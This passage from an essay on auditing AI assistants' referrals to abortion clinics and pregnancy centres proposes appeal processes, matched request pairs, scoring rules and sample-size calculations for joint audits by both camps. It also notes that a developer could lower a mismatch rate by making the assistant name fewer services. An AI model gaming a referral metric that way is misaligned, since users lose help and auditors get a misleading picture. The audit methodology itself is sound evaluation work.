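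A sensible arrangement would be for the developer to publish the criteria, take licences and addresses from public registers, and pay people from both camps to check the entries. They would report problems such as a closed clinic or an unfair label, but neither camp would have a veto.

Wrongly excluded organisations also need a way to appeal. Suppose a developer removes a pregnancy centre because its nurse doesn't appear on the state register, and the centre replies that she is listed under her married name. The developer should have told the centre which criterion it failed and what evidence would settle the matter. Someone who didn't make the original decision should review the reply within a set time, perhaps two weeks. An abortion clinic removed because a register is out of date should get the same appeal process. If a phone number reaches the wrong organisation or a clinic has lost its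 licence, the developer should remove the entry at once and hear the appeal afterwards.

This process would cost money, and campaigners could flood it with complaints. Requiring each complaint to include a document or identify a specific error would keep the number manageable. A reviewer who only checks facts can't settle an appeal against the criteria themselves, such as a pregnancy centre's objection to a rule that every listed service must discuss abortion. The developer has to defend that rule in public or change it, and it will be easier to defend if it applies only when users have asked for advice on all their options.

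## How to test an assistant's referrals

A developer who adopts any of these remedies still has to test whether it works, and critics on both sides will want to check. So far each camp has run its own audits. Researchers who disagree sometimes run a joint experiment instead, called an adversarial collaboration. They agree on the questions, the scoring and the meaning of each possible result before anyone sees the data. A group that supports abortion access and a group that opposes it could test referrals this way, with a statistician both accept. They would only need to agree that when a woman asks for a service, the assistant should tell her about one that exists and provides what she asked for, and should describe it honestly.

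### What to measure

| Measure | What auditors count | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Service mismatch rate | Referrals to an organisation that can't provide what the user asked for | All referrals |
| Mission disclosure rate | Referrals that mention the organisation's moral or political aim | Referrals to organisations whose aim bears on the advice |
| Single-number share | Answers that give only one phone number | Answers to questions that leave several options open |
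| Dead or invented contacts | Names and numbers that don't work, don't exist or don't belong together | All contacts given |
| Requests met | Answers with at least one working service of the kind requested | All requests for a kind of service, counted separately for each camp |
| No referral | Answers that name no service | All answers |

The last column matters more than it may seem. Suppose an assistant names one service in 20 of 100 answers and none in the other 80, and two of the 20 services are unsuitable. Its mismatch rate is 10% of referrals but only 2% of answers. A developer could lower the rate per answer just by making the assistant name fewer services, so auditors also need to report how often it names none.

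One measure isn't enough to test referrals. For example, the German answers listed Caritas, which doesn't issue the counselling certificate, beside centres that do, so a woman who needed the certificate got both a useless referral and a useful one. The mismatch rate counts the useless referral, and the share of requests met reflects the useful one.

Mismatches are easiest to score against an official list. Investigate Europe's *AI chatbots lure vulnerable gamblers to unlicensed betting websites* reports such a check on gambling referrals, which found that chatbots had recommended dozens of sites that European regulators had blacklisted or fined for operating without a domestic licence. Readers could accept that result whatever they thought of gambling.

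Auditors should report each measure separately. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which the company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots. The answers about elections "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time". Nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error, so many of the failures must have been of another kind, but a developer can't tell from the combined figure what to fix.

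### Writing the requests

The choice of questions can decide much of a test's result. *Assessing the Accuracy of Information on Medication Abortion* (Mediboina, Badam and Chodavarapu, 2024) drew its 14 questions partly from a list published by the National Abortion Federation, the association of abortion providers. Such a list suits women who have chosen an abortion better than women who hope to avoid one. Wording matters too. MRC Free Speech America asked four chatbots "What is a crisis pregnancy center?" and objected that three of them used or recommended Planned Parenthood as a source. But "crisis pregnancy center" is the critics' term, so a search for it may well return pages written by critics.

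It helps to word test questions as real users do. *Can an LLM tell me if I can legally get an abortion?*, a pilot study by Encarnación and Metaxa at the University of Pennsylvania, based six questions on posts from Reddit forums about abortion, legal advice and women's lives. Kubitza's *ChatGPT als digitale Anlaufstelle für Beratungsanliegen zum Thema Schwangerschaftsabbruch* (2024) tested ChatGPT in German with both the formal word for abortion and the everyday "Abtreibung", which people seem to type into Google more often. A joint audit could collect equal numbers of questions from abortion clinics' and pregnancy centres' phone lines, remove anything that identifies the callers, and add common web searches. It should include both keywords and full sentences. *Zwischen Suchmaschine und Gesprächspartner* (2026), from the German media regulator Medienanstalt NRW, examined whether people use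 keywords or full sentences when they ask chatbots about politics.

Each request then needs a second version that differs only in the user's outlook. Sometimes the outlook should not change the referral. For example, in one version a woman writes that she has taken mifepristone, has soaked two pads an hour since lunch and is relieved to be ending the pregnancy. In the other, she describes the same bleeding but regrets taking the drug. She needs an emergency department in both cases, and both answers should say so first.

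In other pairs, the outlook changes what the user wants. One woman asks for an abortion clinic that won't try to talk her out of it, and the other asks for a pregnancy centre that won't push abortion. Auditors then compare how often each gets what she asked for. The method also works for vaccines, where one parent might ask for a paediatrician who follows the full schedule and another for one who will accept a slower schedule.

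The requests should come from several places, including rural ones. When Encarnación and Metaxa asked ChatGPT about Alabama, Pennsylvania and New Jersey, it invented a compulsory 24-hour wait in New Jersey. Some requests should leave out the place, because Kubitza expected people not to name their town in a first message. ChatGPT never asked where the user lived, and its answers described the rules in "some countries". *Evaluating Biases in Context-Dependent Health Questions* (2024) has a good way to score such answers, in which raters tick every US state where the answer is correct. For a referral, they could tick the states whose residents the clinic can legally see.

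The two camps may never agree on what an assistant should tell a 14-year-old who wants abortion pills, so a joint audit could report results for minors separately, showing each camp's scores side by side.

### Collecting the answers

An assistant may answer differently when the user is logged in, especially if it remembers earlier conversations that reveal her views. Web search can also change the answer. Campaign for Accountability tested only logged-out versions, while Kubitza used an account created for the research. Testing every combination quickly becomes unmanageable. Forty requests, four places, two ages, two login states, search on and off, three runs and five assistants would produce 19,200 answers.

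To reduce the number of answers needed, testers could write 200 pairs of requests and assign each pair at random to one combination of place, age and settings. Each assistant would then give 400 answers. The two requests in a pair differ only in outlook, so a consistent difference between their answers can't come from the place, age or settings.

Auditors should send both requests in a matched pair at about the same time. States United's *AI and Elections*, an audit of answers to voters' questions, reports that Google's AI began replacing written summaries with lists of links around 2 February 2026. If auditors had sent one camp's requests in January and the other's in March, that change could have looked like political bias.

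Some requests also need repeating, because chatbots choose their words partly at random and can give different answers even when their information hasn't changed. In *Automating untruths*, McMahon and McMahon (2024) asked ChatGPT 65 questions about using abortion pills without a clinician. They thought repeats unnecessary because the model received no new information, though they also call it "nondeterministic". Encarnación and Metaxa asked each question three times and judged only 19% of the 36 sets of answers consistent. Their standard was harsh, since they marked a set as inconsistent if the cited sources changed, even when the text said the same thing. For referrals, it would be enough to check whether the same organisations came up each time.

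The results of one round of testing will also go out of date quickly. For a year, Mejova, Robertson and colleagues (2025) audited the ads Google showed to people seeking abortion information across the United States, which shows that auditors can cover many places over a long period.

### Scoring the answers

Auditors should publish their scoring rules before they collect any answers. The rules should list the organisations whose aims matter and the words that count as disclosing those aims. For a pregnancy centre, "opposes abortion" would count, but "faith-based" would not, because many religious organisations don't oppose abortion. For Planned Parenthood, "provides abortions and campaigns for legal access" would count, but "reproductive health provider" would not.

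Two raters, one from each camp, should then score every answer separately, without knowing which assistant wrote it. Kubitza's study shows why the raters' views matter. Its four raters were a gynaecologist and counsellors from the German Red Cross, Pro Familia and Donum Vitae, an association founded by Catholics that does issue the certificate. The panel was broader than most but included nobody from a group that wants abortion banned. One test user wanted an abortion but said her religion considered it a sin, and ChatGPT suggested talking to a respected religious leader. Kubitza classes this advice as potentially harmful because the leader might put pressure on her. An anti-abortion rater might have called it the most useful sentence in the answer. A written rule can't settle that dispute, but raters can use one to check a narrower point, such as whether ChatGPT mentioned that the leader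 might take a side.

Kubitza also notes that the answers the panel found unbiased put the woman's right to decide first, which is a pro-choice position. Raters may not notice an assumption they share with the assistant.

Rules should also separate checkable statements from warnings. In The Daily Wire's test, ChatGPT said that crisis pregnancy centres "are not medical clinics" and may "manipulate or pressure" a visitor. Raters can check the first statement, which is wrong about some centres, against a licence register. For the warning, they can record whether the assistant gives similar warnings about abortion providers that have faced complaints.

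The auditors then report how far the raters agreed. A simple percentage can mislead, because two raters who tick "disclosed" nearly every time will agree often by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Suppose the raters agree on 90% of answers. If each ticks "disclosed" half the time, chance alone would produce 50% agreement, and kappa is 0.80, which is good. If each ticks it 90% of the time, chance alone would produce 82% agreement, and kappa is only 0.44, so the rule probably needs rewriting. Where the raters still disagree, the auditors should publish both scores instead of asking a third person to pick one.

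Testers should also publish every transcript, including the answers that passed. They need some new requests for the next round, because developers could otherwise fix only the assistant's answers to the published ones.

### How many answers are enough

Campaign for Accountability found Heartbeat's number in seven of ten answers. If those were ten independent answers from a much larger set, the 95% interval for the true rate comes from Wilson's formula, with $\hat p = 0.7$, $n = 10$ and $z = 1.96$:

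$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}} \approx 40\% \text{ to } 89\%$$

So the assistants might have given the helpline number in fewer than half of such answers or in nearly all of them. The interval also covers only the two questions the group asked, so it can't show how often assistants mention the helpline when women word their questions differently.

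The European journalists' 17% for Profemina comes from a much larger test. To estimate a rate of 17% to within five percentage points, auditors need

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.17 \times 0.83}{0.05^2} \approx 217$$

independent answers. The journalists' design, with 252, seems to pass. But they asked seven questions in each conversation, and an assistant that has mentioned Profemina once is likely to mention it again. If $m$ is the number of answers per conversation and $r$ the correlation between them, the effective number of answers is

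$$\frac{252}{1 + (m-1)r} = \frac{252}{1 + 6 \times 0.3} = 90$$

With 90 independent answers, the margin is about eight points, so the true rate could be from about 9% to 25%. The journalists could check the assumed correlation of 0.3 against their own data. If it is right, they would need about 608 answers, or 87 conversations, to reach a margin of five points. In the design Chernobylskaya describes, each combination of assistant, woman and language had only one conversation, so a difference between two of the invented women could be due to chance. Long conversations are still worth testing because people have them, but auditors who want a precise rate should ask only one question per conversation.

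Comparing the two camps takes more answers than estimating one rate. If an assistant meets 90% of one camp's requests and 80% of the other's, auditors need about 200 independent answers per side to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap, which is why the design above uses 200 pairs. Failing to detect a gap doesn't prove equal treatment, because a small test can miss even a large gap. The camps could agree beforehand to count a gap of less than ten points as equal, and pass an assistant only if the entire 95% confidence interval for the gap falls within that limit. With 200 answers per side and success rates around 85%, the interval extends about seven points either way, so an assistant would pass only if the observed gap were less than about three points.

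Invented organisations are probably rarer, so a small test may find none. If 300 independent answers contain no invented contact, auditors can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. With only ten such answers, they could say only that it is below about 26%.

### Academic tests and health benchmarks

Academic researchers have mostly tested whether answers are correct. Encarnación and Metaxa found that 34% of 108 long answers about abortion law were incorrect and 45% incomplete. They also found that 76% advised the user to consult a health or legal professional, but they didn't score whether the user could find a suitable one. They didn't report how well raters agreed, and they checked the answers partly against summaries by abortion-rights organisations. A joint audit would check answers against the statutes and have a lawyer from each side review the answer key.

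McMahon and McMahon found that ChatGPT overstated the risks of using abortion pills without a clinician. They scored the answers themselves, so a reader who opposes such abortions would want another rater to check this finding about medical accuracy.

Kubitza came closest to testing a referral. One of the study's 20 questions was which counselling centre is good before an abortion. ChatGPT gave general tips for finding one and didn't mention that the centre must be able to issue the certificate. That was in November 2023, with a free version that couldn't search the web. By 2026 chatbots were naming actual centres, including Caritas. The 2023 answer named no centre, so an audit that counted only mismatches would have given it a perfect score.

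Health benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, cover even less of this. MedQA consists of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, and the clinical section of MMLU is also multiple choice, so neither tests whether a model can find a clinic. *RELIANCE* (2026), which evaluates models using reproductive-health content from TikTok, reports that models that score impressively on such tests still need better data to steer users away from inaccuracies and harms.

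OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, scores models on 5,000 health conversations using criteria written by doctors. One of its themes, "emergency referrals", covers whether the model tells people to seek urgent care when they need it, which matters for a woman who is bleeding heavily. But HealthBench doesn't check whether a named clinic offers the right service or who runs it. States United's election audit comes closer, because it tracks whether answers send voters to official state sources. A benchmark for medical referrals could combine that idea with HealthBench's criteria, but its answer key would need constant updating as clinics open, move and close.

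### What happened after the referral

Even a perfect audit with invented users can't show whether anyone called the number, who answered or what happened next. Many real users probably act on what they read. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) found that participants often made health decisions based only on information from a chatbot.

Existing figures cover only part of the path from answer to care. Girl Effect, a charity that runs health chatbots for girls, reports that users of its generative AI version were about 13% more likely to say they intended to use offline services, but this figure doesn't measure whether they did. Women on Web can count requests for pills, and found that visitors from ChatGPT in the Philippines, Brazil, the United States and Indonesia were more likely to request them than visitors from other sources. But it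 has no data on the women ChatGPT sent elsewhere.

A better study would start with the users. McMahon and McMahon cite a possible model, a national study by Upadhyay, Cartwright and Grossman that followed people searching Google for abortion care. Researchers could use advertisements or an invitation inside the assistant to recruit women who have just asked it about a pregnancy. Each woman would say what kind of help she wanted and share the answer she received, and the researchers would contact her after one week and again after six.

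Researchers would ask each woman whether she called the service, whether it did what she needed, whether she knew who ran it, how many days she lost and whether she had any complications. The test needs support from both sides of the abortion debate, so the main outcome should be whether she got the help she had said she wanted or, if she changed her mind, the help she wanted then. Counting either abortions or births as successes would immediately lose one side's support.

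Women who follow a referral may differ from women who ignore it, so comparing the two groups could mislead. With a developer's help, researchers could randomly assign consenting users to different versions of a sound referral, such as one with a mission clause and one with only the service's name and what it provides. They should never assign anyone to a service they know to be unsuitable. If 60% of women reach suitable help with one version and 70% with the other, the study would need about 350 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 30% drop out, it would have to recruit about 1,000 in total. The researchers would also have to try hard to trace the dropouts, since women who had a bad experience may be the least willing to reply.

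Privacy would be the hardest part, especially in states with abortion bans. Before they recruit anyone, the researchers should get legal protection against demands for the data. They should store contact details separately from the answers and delete them after the last interview. Some women will still refuse to take part, and they may be the ones with the most to fear from a bad referral.
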